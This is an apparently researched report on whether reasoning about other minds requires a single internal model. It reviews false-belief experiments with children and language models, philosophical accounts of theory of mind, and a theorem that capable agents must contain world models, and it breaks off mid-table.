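# Does reasoning about other minds require one consistent internal model, and how could we tell?

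## Theory of mind, its tests, and two explanations of success

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others, and to use them to predict and explain behaviour. A driver uses it when she slows down because a pedestrian seems not to have noticed the car. The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly, only inferred, and because the inferred states can be used to predict what others will do. They left open whether a chimpanzee's theory would be good or complete.

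Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videotapes of a person in a cage trying to reach bananas. The bananas were overhead, outside the bars, or behind a box, which in one tape held heavy cement blocks. Sarah then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah thought the person wanted the bananas and knew how to get them.

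Premack and Woodruff also considered rival explanations. Matching objects in the photograph to objects on the tape would not have helped Sarah, because every scene contained all of the objects. She might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it, since she had reached and climbed for things herself. Or she might have put herself in the person's place and picked what she would have done, which requires no view about what the person knows. Premack and Woodruff conceded that this experiment could not decide between the remaining explanations.

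### The false-belief task and its control

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on that paper saw that an observer can often predict what somebody will do just by looking at the world, a general difficulty that Bloom and German (2000) restate in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. If there is chocolate in the basket and Sally is searching for food, she may well go to the basket, and an observer with no notion of belief could predict this. A prediction based on Sally's beliefs differs from one based on the world only when she is wrong about where the chocolate is.

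Psychologists therefore use the false-belief task, in which the test-taker must predict someone's behaviour from a belief that the test-taker knows to be wrong. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised one for children in 1983, and *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted it into the version that became standard. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker is asked where Sally will look for the chocolate when she comes back.

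The right answer is the basket. Children younger than about four usually say the box, where the chocolate really is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children all over the world go from consistently answering wrong to consistently answering right, typically in the preschool years. A correct answer rules out one simple explanation, that the child merely reported where the chocolate is.

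The true-belief control tells the same story, except that Sally watches Anne move the chocolate, so the right answer is now the box. *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart* (Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür, 2020) explains that psychologists designed the control with the youngest children in mind. Three-year-olds typically pass it but fail the false-belief story. They can evidently follow a plot with two characters and understand the question, so those demands don't explain the failure. The control can also catch test-takers who get the false-belief story right for the wrong reason.

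That second use matters because a valid test must meet two conditions, which *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) takes from earlier work. The mental state being tested must differ from the test-taker's own, and success must not be explainable by an easier process. The false-belief task meets the first condition by design, and nearly all the argument is about the second.

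### One answer explained twice

Suppose that a child, or a machine, says "the basket".

One explanation is that the system answers using an internal model of other minds, meaning a set of representations that stands for others' mental states and how these cause behaviour, and that the system reuses across tasks. Sally saw the chocolate go into the basket, so she believes it is there. She was away when Anne moved it, so her belief hasn't changed. She wants the chocolate, and people look for what they want where they believe it to be, so she will look in the basket. This fits the usual minimum for "mindreading" given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997): representing attitudes such as belief and desire, representing their contents, and appreciating how the attitudes are related.

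The other explanation is that the answer comes from a task-specific heuristic, a rule that maps the surface cues of one kind of task to the right answer without representing mental states. For example, the rule "answer with the place where the object was first put" gives the right answer, the basket, even though it doesn't mention Sally.

In the true-belief control, Sally watches the move, so a system that represents her belief will answer "the box", while the first-place rule still gives "the basket". But a sceptic can change the rule to "answer with the place where the object was when Sally was last in the room", which gets both stories right. This new rule fails if Anne telephones Sally and tells her about the move, but the sceptic can then add a clause about telephone calls, and so on. Each variant of the story eliminates some rules, and the surviving rules get longer and look more and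 more like a record of what Sally knows.

Developmental psychologists have argued for years about a rule like this that children may use, which William Fabricius and colleagues call perceptual access reasoning. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) describes the rule in two steps. First, someone who sees knows, and someone who does not see does not know. Second, someone who knows acts correctly, and someone who does not know acts incorrectly. A child who follows this rule expects Sally to go to the wrong place. The standard story has only one wrong place, the basket, so the child passes without any idea of what Sally thinks.

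The table works out what each approach gives in four versions of the story.

| Version | Represents Sally's belief | "Where it was first put" | "Where it really is" | Perceptual access rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne moves the chocolate while Sally is away | basket | basket | box | basket |
| Sally watches the move, then leaves and returns | box | basket | box | basket |
| As in the first version, with an empty cupboard as a third place | basket | basket | box | basket or cupboard |
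| Anne moves the chocolate while Sally is away, then puts it back | basket | basket | basket | box |

The results with children are mixed. Fabricius's group found that 65% of five-year-olds failed the three-place version, compared with 36% for the two-place version (reported in Pesch, Semenov and Carlson, 2020, *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*). But in a replication that replaced three yes-or-no questions with an open question, children did well on both versions. The true-belief failures have been harder to dismiss. Several laboratories have found that when children begin to pass the false-belief task, at around four, they also begin to fail the true-belief control, and they don't recover until around eight to ten.

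That is what the perceptual access rule would produce. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür suggest instead that the question is so trivial that children old enough to wonder why an adult is asking it suspect a trick. In support, they found that children did well on a wordless version of the control and, under some conditions, on a spoken version that the experimenter introduced as containing "baby questions".

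Schidelko and Rakoczy tested the two accounts against each other with 165 children aged four to seven. In the most important condition, the story had two characters, one of whom saw the object move and then left, while the other missed the move. The perceptual access rule gives the right answer only for the character who missed the move, and answering with the object's real location is right only for the one who saw it. Children answered both questions correctly well above chance. On the ordinary true-belief story, children who had already passed a false-belief task were right only about 20% of the time.

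Fabricius replied in 2026 that the result depended on the oldest children. In October, Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) answered in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* that the relevant children are those who had passed the false-belief screening, and that every age group among them got at least 75% of the true-belief questions right. They grant that the analysis was formally exploratory and that children who understand belief may still sometimes fall back on the simpler rule.

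This is decent evidence that the perceptual access rule is not the full explanation. It is weaker evidence for an internal model, because the repaired rule above ("where the object was when this character was last in the room") would also give the right answers in the two-character story.

### Reasoning with nothing specific to minds

A third possible explanation is that the test-taker keeps track of objects and how things stood at different times, then answers from the older version of the scene. This requires no internal model of minds, but it is a general skill rather than a narrow trick, and people also use it to interpret out-of-date maps.

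Debbie Zaitchik's false-photograph task, from 1990, has the same structure as the false-belief task, but a photograph goes out of date instead of a belief. As The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* retells it, Sally puts a ball in the basket and takes a Polaroid picture, and then Anne moves the ball. The child is asked where the ball will be in the picture. Three-year-olds fail this task too. Bloom and German describe another task that involves neither a false belief nor a photograph. A marble sits in a box behind a screen, while in front of the screen the experimenter moves a second marble from a replica box to a replica basket. Three-year-olds also answer incorrectly when asked where the marble behind the screen is.

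So a three-year-old's failure on the Sally-Anne task may have little to do with reasoning about minds, and a later success might come from getting better at handling two versions of one scene. But Bloom and German point out that older autistic children in several studies passed the photograph and screen tasks and failed the false-belief task, which suggests that it requires something the other tasks don't.

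General-purpose reasoning is harder to rule out than any heuristic because it is flexible. The first-place rule fails as soon as the plot changes, but a good general reasoner can handle a new plot. Success across many different stories is therefore evidence against narrow rules, but not much evidence against general reasoning.

Writers use "domain-general" in two senses. It can mean that an ability works across social situations that differ on the surface, such as hidden chocolate, office politics and a bluff at cards. It can also mean that the ability is general-purpose, with nothing in it specific to minds. An ability can be domain-general in the first sense but not the second. Some philosophers and psychologists posit a theory-of-mind "module", a mental mechanism dedicated to working out what others think, and call it domain-specific because only a restricted class of inputs activates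 it. Such a module could still handle every social situation a person meets. From here on, "domain-general" means only that an ability works across social situations.

### Language models and memorised tests

A language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers train it on enormous quantities of text, mostly from the internet, by adjusting the numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how they then train it further on examples of properly followed instructions and on human ratings of its answers, and train "reasoning" models to produce intermediate steps before an answer. Nobody writes in a rule about beliefs, so whatever a language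 model does with Sally, it learned in training.

A language model could pass the false-belief task by recalling published text, a worry that hardly comes up with four-year-olds, who have not read the research. The task is the subject of hundreds of articles and chapters, many of which give the story and the right answer together. Keller and Eisenmann note that published collections of such tests were probably in the training data of GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind many of the early results.

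Researchers have responded by writing new items, as de Haan and colleagues did, or by generating them automatically. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) uses a program to assemble long stories interspersed with random events, so any given story is very unlikely to have appeared in training text. New wording deals with memorised sentences but does less about memorised plots. If the object still starts in one place and moves while somebody is out, the first-place rule still works. New items also go out of date quickly, because developers may use them to update the next version of a model. Hu, Sosa and Ullman call this "training away" in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), since the answers improve while the underlying computation may stay the same.

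Better scores will not settle the question either. De Haan and colleagues found that recent reasoning models hold up much better than their predecessors when the tests change. They still considered greater reliability in finding the right solution a more plausible explanation than a fundamentally new way of reasoning about minds.

### Necessity and evidence

Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to an ambiguity in what it means to "have" theory of mind. Some researchers mean that a system gives the answers people give, while others mean that it reaches them by the computations people use. For example, a system that looks up every product in a stored table gives the same answers as one that multiplies, but it uses a different computation. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a robot has a single instruction, to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot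 would pass the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows self-recognition by touching a mark on its forehead, without recognising itself.

However, an internal model need not be the same as the human one. A chimpanzee or a language model might represent beliefs and desires quite differently from us and still use one set of representations for everything. So this report does not use the human computation as its standard, and the two questions are these.

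- **Necessity.** Must any system that predicts and explains others' behaviour correctly, across social situations that differ on the surface, contain one internal model that it reuses across them? Or could a collection of separate rules do as well?
- **Evidence.** Given a particular child, animal or language model, which observations would be likely if it had such a model, and unlikely if it relied on task-specific heuristics or on general-purpose reasoning?

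Knowing whether reasoning about other minds requires an internal model would only partly help interpret test results. If general success required such a model, it would prove that the reasoner had one. But experimenters only observe success on a finite list of tests, and for any finite list, some set of rules, however long, gets every item right.

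## What would count as a single model of other minds

If a long enough list of rules can pass any finite set of tests, then having a single internal model must require more than passing them. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed two kinds of extra condition. The first concerns what the system can do with its knowledge of minds, such as predict and explain from the same principles, and the second concerns how the causes inside the system are organized.

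### Theory-theory

According to theory-theory, people literally have a theory of mind and understand each other much as physicists understand electrons, by applying general principles about things nobody can observe directly. In the version that the psychologists Alison Gopnik, Henry Wellman and Andrew Meltzoff developed in the 1990s, children build the theory themselves by collecting evidence and revising their ideas. They add the notion of a false belief at around four and keep making smaller changes into early adulthood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other versions. In one, the theory sits in a mental module, which evolution or culture may have supplied. In the other, it is a flexible model that people adjust to the case at hand, and it need not contain anything like written laws. Proponents of the three versions disagree about where the theory comes from and what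 form it takes, but they all think people rely mainly on one body of principles to understand each other.

Principles form a theory rather than just a collection partly because they depend on each other. Bennett (1991) writes in *How to read minds in behavior* that neither belief nor desire helps to explain behaviour without the other. For example, we can infer from Sally's walk to the basket that she wants chocolate only if we already know that she thinks it is there, and vice versa.

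A theory should also both predict and explain behavior. The same model that predicts what Fred will do when he finds the café closed should explain why he went there. The rule "answer with the place where the object was first put" predicts that Sally will look in the basket, but it doesn't explain why she looks there.

### Coherence, abstractness and consistency

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into three criteria and applies them to an OpenAI language model. Coherence means that predictions combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically within one setting. Abstractness means that the system makes the same predictions and inferences in settings that differ on the surface but share a logical structure. Consistency means that its predictions from mental states to actions agree with its inferences from actions back to mental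 states. Each criterion follows from the idea of a theory, whose principles are interconnected, aren't tied to particular places or objects, and support reasoning in both directions.

A system can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose Sally is in a kitchen with two tins, one near and one far. One holds chocolate and the other biscuits, and she may be wrong about which is which. A good reasoner expects her to open the tin she thinks holds what she wants, or the near one if she would be happy with either. Now suppose Ben is at a station with two queues, one short and one long. One leads to a tea kiosk and the other to a coffee kiosk, and he may also be wrong about which is which. His choice has the same structure as Sally's, with waiting in place of walking.

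| System | In the kitchen | At the station | Working back from an action | What it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen specialist | Combines Sally's wants, beliefs and walking distance correctly | Guesses | "She wants chocolate", whatever Sally did | Coherence only |
| Least-effort rule | Always predicts the near tin | Always predicts the short queue | Takes a long walk or wait as a sign that the person wants what they think is there | Abstractness only |
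| Paired rules | Sally opens the tin she thinks holds chocolate, whatever she wants | Ben joins the short queue if he wants tea and the long one if he wants coffee, whatever he believes | Reverses the rule for that setting | Consistency only |

The least-effort rule is inconsistent because its explanation of an action can fail to predict that action. When Sally opens the far tin, the system concludes that she wanted what she thought was in it. But given that same desire and belief, it predicts that she will open the near tin.

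None of the three systems in the table looks much like a theory of mind, so it is reasonable to require all three criteria together. But the criteria apply to a system's answers, and a system could meet all three without any internal model.

### A machine with all the right answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes the extreme case, a machine that converses by looking up its replies. The number of different conversations two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers picks out all the ones in which one side makes sense, perhaps by asking what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three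 lines, and so on. It can respond sensibly to anything the judge types for an hour. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it showed belonged to the programmers.

Aunt Bertha presumably understands people, so the machine's answers about Sally will combine beliefs and desires sensibly, carry over from kitchens to stations, and agree whether it is predicting her actions or explaining them. The machine therefore meets all three criteria, yet nothing in it stands for Sally's belief. If the programmers erased every stored conversation in which someone asks where Sally will look, the machine could still explain just as well why she looked there.

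The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it, and his own calculation supports this. He started from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposed, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour-long conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that a definition has to cover possible cases as well as practical ones. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to answer sensibly, a machine that answers sensibly without being intelligent refutes the definition, even if nobody could build it.

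That reply works equally well against defining an internal model by its answers. It is less useful to someone studying a real child or a real language model, neither of which contains 10^1500 conversations. Block's more worrying suggestion, made in passing, is that a hybrid machine might do about as well as most people by storing a modest number of conversations and adding simple tricks, like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. Sceptics suspect that language models work in more or less this way.

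Block argued only that some ways of producing the right answers don't count as intelligent. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but processed information quite differently. He admitted that he couldn't say what his own machine lacked, beyond a certain "richness" of processing.

Hu and colleagues distinguish giving the same answers as people from computing those answers in the same way, and Block's machine is an extreme case of this difference. They add that researchers may have in mind a third, stronger claim, that the shared computation is theory-like. On this claim, the system has a model of how mental states produce actions and can run it backwards to infer mental states from actions. They note that the positive findings about language models mostly support the claim about answers, while the negative ones mostly challenge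 the claim about computation.

The third claim leaves out a system whose model is theory-like but very different from ours. Muchovej and colleagues designed their tests of abstractness and consistency with this possibility in mind, and compared the language model's answers with each other rather than with human answers.

### One variable between cues and responses

So the definition needs to refer to the system's internal workings. Behaviour reading means predicting others from regularities in their observable behaviour, without attributing mental states. In *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (1996), the psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed that an animal goes beyond this when it treats another's state of mind as an intervening variable, an internal state that many cues feed into and many responses draw on.

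Suppose six cues can each show that Sally knows where the chocolate is: she put it there, saw Anne put it there, heard the lid of the box, read a note, got a phone call, or felt it in the dark. Suppose also that five of an observer's responses depend on whether she knows: he predicts where she will look, predicts what she will tell a friend, decides whether to inform her, judges whether the contents of the box will surprise her, and works out whether he needs to hurry to get the chocolate first.

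Without an intermediate variable, the observer needs a link from each of the six cues to each of the five responses, or 30 links. With one variable, "Sally knows where it is", he needs six links into it and five out of it, or 11. In general, *m* cues and *n* responses need *m* × *n* direct links, or *m* + *n* links through a single variable.

The number of links saved depends on the numbers of cues and responses. With two cues and two responses, there are four links with or without the variable. With only one response, the variable adds a link. It therefore saves no links in an experiment that measures a single response, such as where the child says Sally will look.

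Suppose the observer discovers that Sally has a camera in the kitchen. If he relies on direct links, he needs five new ones and may have to learn them one at a time, whereas with the variable he needs only one, and all five responses adjust. The philosopher Cameron Buckner turned this difference into a criterion in a comment on The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly*. He proposed that an animal represents a mental state if it has an open-ended ability to learn new cues for that state. No fixed set of rules about old cues would explain such an ability. To apply the criterion, experimenters must follow what an animal learns over time, not just what it does on the day of the test.

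Having 11 links instead of 30 isn't enough to show that the single-variable hypothesis is probably true, because simplicity can be measured in more than one way. Both sides of the debate about chimpanzee mindreading have appealed to simplicity. *Snipping or Editing?* recounts how defenders of chimpanzee mindreading point out that one hypothesis unifies many behaviours that would otherwise each need a rule. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk answer that a mindreading chimpanzee would need rules about behaviour too, because behaviour is the only evidence it has. They would keep the rules and remove the variable. The defenders count links, while Povinelli and Vonk count kinds of internal state, so each side finds its own hypothesis simpler.

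The number of arrows in a diagram is not evidence about a brain unless brains and artificial networks reliably used fewer links when they could, which would need to be shown. A language model with billions of adjustable numbers could easily accommodate thirty links. Better evidence would be a pattern in behaviour that is likely under one arrangement and unlikely under the other. The philosopher Elliott Sober's test for a common cause, discussed with the animal experiments, is a way to look for such a pattern.

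Another problem is that an intervening variable needn't be a mental state. Consider an observer who notices empty glasses and a smell of whisky, and expects slurred speech and a stumble on the stairs. He may well connect these through one variable, the amount of alcohol in the person's blood, which is chemical rather than mental. Tad Zawidzki raised the general objection in the same symposium, and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill conceded that he and his co-author Ian Apperly had been wrong to accept Whiten's criterion as sufficient for theory of mind. He still thought that every theory of mind has intervening variables at its core, which seems right. The variable gives unity, but whether it is about minds depends on what feeds into it and what it is used with, such as a separate representation of what Sally wants.

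### Tacit knowledge and common causes

Philosophers of language had already met a version of this problem. Speakers understand sentences they have never heard, but few can state the rules they are following. So what makes it true that they know one set of rules rather than another that gives the same results?

Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "bald" and "happy", which combine to make a hundred sentences. One speaker has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately, while another knows what the twenty words mean and how to combine them. The two agree about every sentence. *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) summarises Evans as answering that the right description of a speaker depends on the causal structure of the physical states behind her dispositions.

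Martin Davies developed the idea, and Heal (1994) states the result in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*. A person has tacit knowledge of a theory if, for each of its principles, a separate element inside her causally connects premises to conclusions, and if the pattern of causes matches the logical pattern of the theory. The evidence is which sentences are lost or change meaning together. If the word-by-word speaker forgets whom a name refers to, she loses the ten sentences that contain it. If she decides that it refers to Harry and not John, those ten sentences all change their meaning. The memoriser can lose or change one of them and keep the other nine.

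For other minds, the test is whether a common cause produces all the outputs that depend on what Sally believes. If so, the system has one rule where Block's machine has a great many. Intervening on that common cause should change where the system expects Sally to look, what it expects her to say, and whether it tells her about the move.

The condition needs tightening because common causes are easy to find. In Block's machine, every answer depends on the mechanism that searches the tape. A child's attention and working memory likewise affect everything she says about Sally. Heal's description supplies a stricter condition, that changing one element should alter a whole class of verdicts and leave unrelated verdicts alone. Changing an element that stands for Sally's belief should affect answers about what Sally will do, but not answers about where the chocolate really is. It should also have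 little effect on answers about out-of-date photographs. If it has a large effect on those, the system may be using a general skill for handling old versions of a scene.

Davies himself denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that modern language models can, because features of their architecture allow them to meet his conditions, including causal systematicity, the condition about common causes. This argument concerns what such networks can acquire, so researchers still have to look inside a particular model to find out whether it has acquired a common cause for its answers about beliefs.

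### Simulation

Simulation theory has been the main rival to theory-theory since the mid-1980s. Its defenders think people don't need principles about minds because they can experiment with their own. To predict what Sally will do, an observer pretends to have her beliefs and desires, decides what to do without acting on it, and attributes that decision to her.

Davies noticed that the causal account of tacit knowledge threatens to erase the apparent difference between simulating a mind and consulting a theory, and Heal pushed the point further with a comparison. Suppose a woman could unhook her heart, feed it pretend inputs and observe the result. To find out how a friend's heart is doing after three flights of stairs, she tests her own this way and observes 120 beats a minute. The size of her heart, its layout and the resilience of its muscle each affect a whole class of such results, just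 as the separate axioms of a theory would. So she has a tacit theory of hearts simply because she has a heart she can use in this way. By the same reasoning, a simulator has a tacit theory of minds.

Heal saw that this would be an odd sort of theory. It could hardly be false of anyone sufficiently like the simulator, and it makes no sense to say that the simulator has forgotten part of it. Heal thought the dispute needed restating, not that theory-theory had won. The restated question is how our ability to think about thoughts relates to our ability to think about the things those thoughts concern.

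A simulator counts as having a single model of other minds, because one decision-making system produces all of her predictions and the pretend beliefs and desires stand for someone else's. She also uses that system to make her own choices, so damage to it should impair those choices as well as her predictions. Her explanations won't automatically be consistent with her predictions, because the system works from beliefs and desires to actions, and explaining an action requires working backwards. To explain why Sally went to the basket, a simulator has to try out different beliefs and desires until some combination produces that action. Explanations she finds this way will fit her predictions, but they may not if she just guesses from what people usually want.

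### A smaller model, or two

Butterfill and Apperly asked how little a creature would need to have a theory of mind. Their minimal version uses registrations instead of beliefs. A person who encounters an object at a place registers it there, and afterwards acts as if it were there, even if it has moved. This is enough to predict that Sally will look in the basket. Encounters cause registrations and registrations cause actions, so a creature that represents them has a small but real internal model.

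The model can't handle some cases, which Butterfill and Apperly call its signature limits. Suppose Sally sees the postman go into the shed and doesn't realise he is her uncle. She believes the postman is in the shed and her uncle is somewhere else. A registration connects Sally to a man and a place, and the postman and her uncle are the same man, so a creature that represents only registrations can't represent her mistake. Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues found that younger children fail to track false beliefs about identity, although other experiments suggest that 14-month-olds understand identity itself well enough. Butterfill thought this was a reason to take the minimal theory seriously, but not a decisive one.

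Apperly and Butterfill propose more broadly that adults keep the minimal system for quick judgements and run a fuller one alongside it, which would mean that people have two models of other minds. Renée Baillargeon and others think instead that children have one theory with the same basic concepts from infancy, and that they fail spoken tasks because of limits on memory, language and self-control. On either view, a conflict between an adult's quick reaction to Sally and considered answer does not show that the adult relies on a collection of task-specific heuristics.

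### Many methods

Andrews (2012), in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, thinks the search for a single mechanism starts from a mistaken view of how adults predict behaviour. We expect a shopper to go to the checkout before she leaves because that is what shoppers do, and we don't need to work out her beliefs. We also predict people from their moods, personalities, past behaviour, social roles and group memberships. Andrews argues that some of these methods give the right prediction even when the person has a false belief. For example, someone who knows that Sally always looks in the basket first will correctly predict where she will look without considering what she thinks.

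Andrews calls her view pluralism. She holds that several mechanisms support our social skills and that a creature can have more or fewer of them, so understanding others is a matter of degree. She requires only that the creature can tell agents from other things, and that it can build and use models of individuals that include a variety of their properties.

This is a convincing description of everyday life, and it undermines the quick argument that people must have one theory of mind because they get along socially. But the different methods still need to be integrated. Suppose the shopper thinks that her husband has already paid. She will walk straight past the checkout, and an observer who predicts this has to let a belief override a routine. Andrews comes close to granting the need for integration by requiring models of individuals, since such a model can combine a person's beliefs with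 her moods and habits. Some other pluralists say outright that a theory of mind remains at the centre and draws on the other methods.

Pluralism causes more problems for the consistency criterion. Theory-theorists usually assume that we use the same ability to predict and explain behavior, but Andrews denies this. If we predict what the shopper will do from routine and later explain what she did by her reasons, the prediction and explanation may disagree even though we are good at both. A fair test of consistency should therefore give the system some of the person's mental states and ask about the others, as Muchovej and colleagues did, so that prediction and explanation both rely on beliefs and desires.

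### Fragments and degrees

A thinker can also know something and fail to use it everywhere it applies. The philosopher David Lewis admitted that he had believed that a street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never had all three beliefs in mind together. On the view that belief is fragmented, this is quite normal, because a person's beliefs come in separate bodies, each more or less consistent, and different situations call up different ones.

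Knowledge of other minds could be fragmented too. A man may say, correctly, that Sally doesn't know the chocolate is in the box, and a minute later ask her to bring him "the box with the chocolate in it". Muchovej and colleagues raise the related possibility that language models build a narrow causal model for each domain and so end up with many conflicting theories of mind. The two conditions produce similar mistakes, but a reminder may be enough to carry a belief from one context to another, whereas a domain's model that lacks some principle has to learn it.

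This suggests that unity comes in degrees, as the link counts show for the same six cues and five responses. If one variable collects the three cues about what Sally perceived for herself, another collects the three about what she learned in other ways, and each feeds all five responses, there are 16 links. If a single variable collects all six cues but feeds only three of the responses, and the cues link directly to the other two, there are 21. Both arrangements lie between the fully unified 11 and the fully separate 30, and any cutoff for "one model" would be arbitrary. It is more useful to ask how many of the cues, responses and settings share a representation. For example, a system might use the same representation of belief for scenes in kitchens and offices, but something separate for bluffing at cards.

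### One model that is wrong

None of these accounts requires the internal model to be correct. Muchovej and colleagues give the example of a man at a film festival who goes to the later of two screenings, believing that it is a romance. A system infers from this that he likes action films. If the same system, when told that someone likes action films and believes the later screening is a romance, predicts that he will go to it, then the system is consistent even though its theory of people is bad.

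A more realistic case is the perceptual access rule that children may use, in which seeing leads to knowing and knowing leads to acting correctly. Knowing is the intervening variable between seeing and acting. A child who applied the rule to every kind of story, and who also inferred from a wrong action that the person hadn't seen, would have something much closer to a small false theory than to a trick for one test. The distinction between heuristics and internal models is therefore less sharp than the Sally-Anne task alone suggests.

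Adults may be in the same position. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that our everyday psychology is probably false and that the beliefs and desires it describes may not exist. Peter Carruthers made a more moderate argument in 2025, that the standard belief–desire picture accounts poorly for habits, fast skilled actions and much of what we do out of emotion. If an internal model had to be true, nobody might have one.

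Accuracy scores are therefore a poor measure of whether a system has a single model, since a large collection of good rules can score highly and a single model with one false principle can score badly. But the two should produce different patterns of error. A false principle in a shared model causes related errors wherever the system relies on it, while separate rules can fail one at a time.

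## Whether general success requires a model: the formal arguments

A shared model and a collection of rules may fail in different ways, but a good enough collection of rules might not fail at all. Several arguments are meant to rule this out, one based on counting cases and the others on mathematical proof.

### Too many cases for a table

Suppose a kitchen has five objects and six places to put them, and Sally, Anne and Ben each have a belief about where every object is. A full description of the situation needs four lists of locations, one for each person's beliefs and one for where the objects really are. Each list has five entries, so there are twenty entries with six possible values each, which gives 6^20, or about 3.7 × 10^15, possible situations. Listing them at one per second would take more than 100 million years. If the description also covers what each person thinks each of the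 others believes, it needs thirty more entries, and the number of possible situations rises to about 8 × 10^38.

No child or language model has learned the right answer to each of these situations separately. Block's conversation machine is even less feasible. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, estimated that the machine could not keep up its side of a conversation for a minute, even if it used the whole known universe for storage.

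So the system can't be memorising every situation, but it may still lack an internal model. Where Sally will look for the chocolate depends on only one of the twenty entries. The rule "answer with the place where the object was when this character was last in the room" finds the answer in the story and ignores everything else, so it works for all 3.7 × 10^15 situations without storing any of them. Similarly, there are 9 × 10^15 sixteen-digit numbers, but anyone can tell whether one of them is even by looking at the last digit. A sceptic could even propose fifteen unconnected rules, one for each pairing of a person with an object, with six possible answers each, or ninety cases in all.

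Rules like these generalise locally, to any arrangement of objects and people within one kind of plot. They still fail if someone telephones Sally. The number of situations measures how much can vary, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to get the answer.

The number of situations also depends on what the observer already knows. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) illustrates this with a painting, where background knowledge lets a viewer treat many geometric shapes as one familiar thing. In the kitchen, someone who knows that the cup and saucer always move together has four objects to track instead of five, which reduces the number of situations by a factor of about 1,300. The counting argument therefore shows that a successful system must use regularities, but many different sets of regularities would be enough.

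### Agents that can pursue many goals

Researchers have long disagreed about whether an intelligent agent needs a model of its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model and the agent can keep looking at it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent must have such a model if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

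They use "world model" to mean an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which are how likely each next state is given the current state and the agent's action. Other researchers use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that they apply it to video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see the current state, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. The next state depends only on the current one and the agent's action, with probabilities that never change.

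A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A goal-conditioned policy chooses them based on a goal and what has happened so far. The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions, immediately, at the next step or eventually. These can be sub-goals in a sequence, and a goal can consist of several sequences joined by "or". The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so "go to the kitchen, boil the kettle, then take Sally her tea" has a depth of three.

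Richens and colleagues measure an agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible performance, by a failure rate δ. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Now suppose an agent has a failure rate of at most δ on all goals up to depth *n*, where *n* is greater than 1. The theorem is that its policy determines an estimate of every transition probability. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

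√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event that happens half the time, a perfect agent yields an estimate within 0.1 of the truth at depth 51 and within 0.01 at depth 5,001. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate needs depth 501 to get within 0.1. So even a poor agent must encode an accurate model if it sustains this level of success over long enough sequences. Rare events are an exception. If something happens 1% of the time, the permitted error at depth 51 is about 0.02, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still be within the permitted error.

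### Extracting the model from the agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot can ring a bell in the kitchen, and each ring brings Sally in from the garden 70% of the time. The robot must ring the bell ten times, with Sally back in the garden before each ring. At the start, it must switch on a red lamp to commit to her coming at most *r* times, or a green lamp to commit to her coming more than *r* times. It succeeds only if the number of times she comes matches the lamp, so its best policy is to choose whichever outcome is more likely.

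| *r* | Chance that Sally comes at most *r* times | Chance that she comes more than *r* times | Better lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | red |

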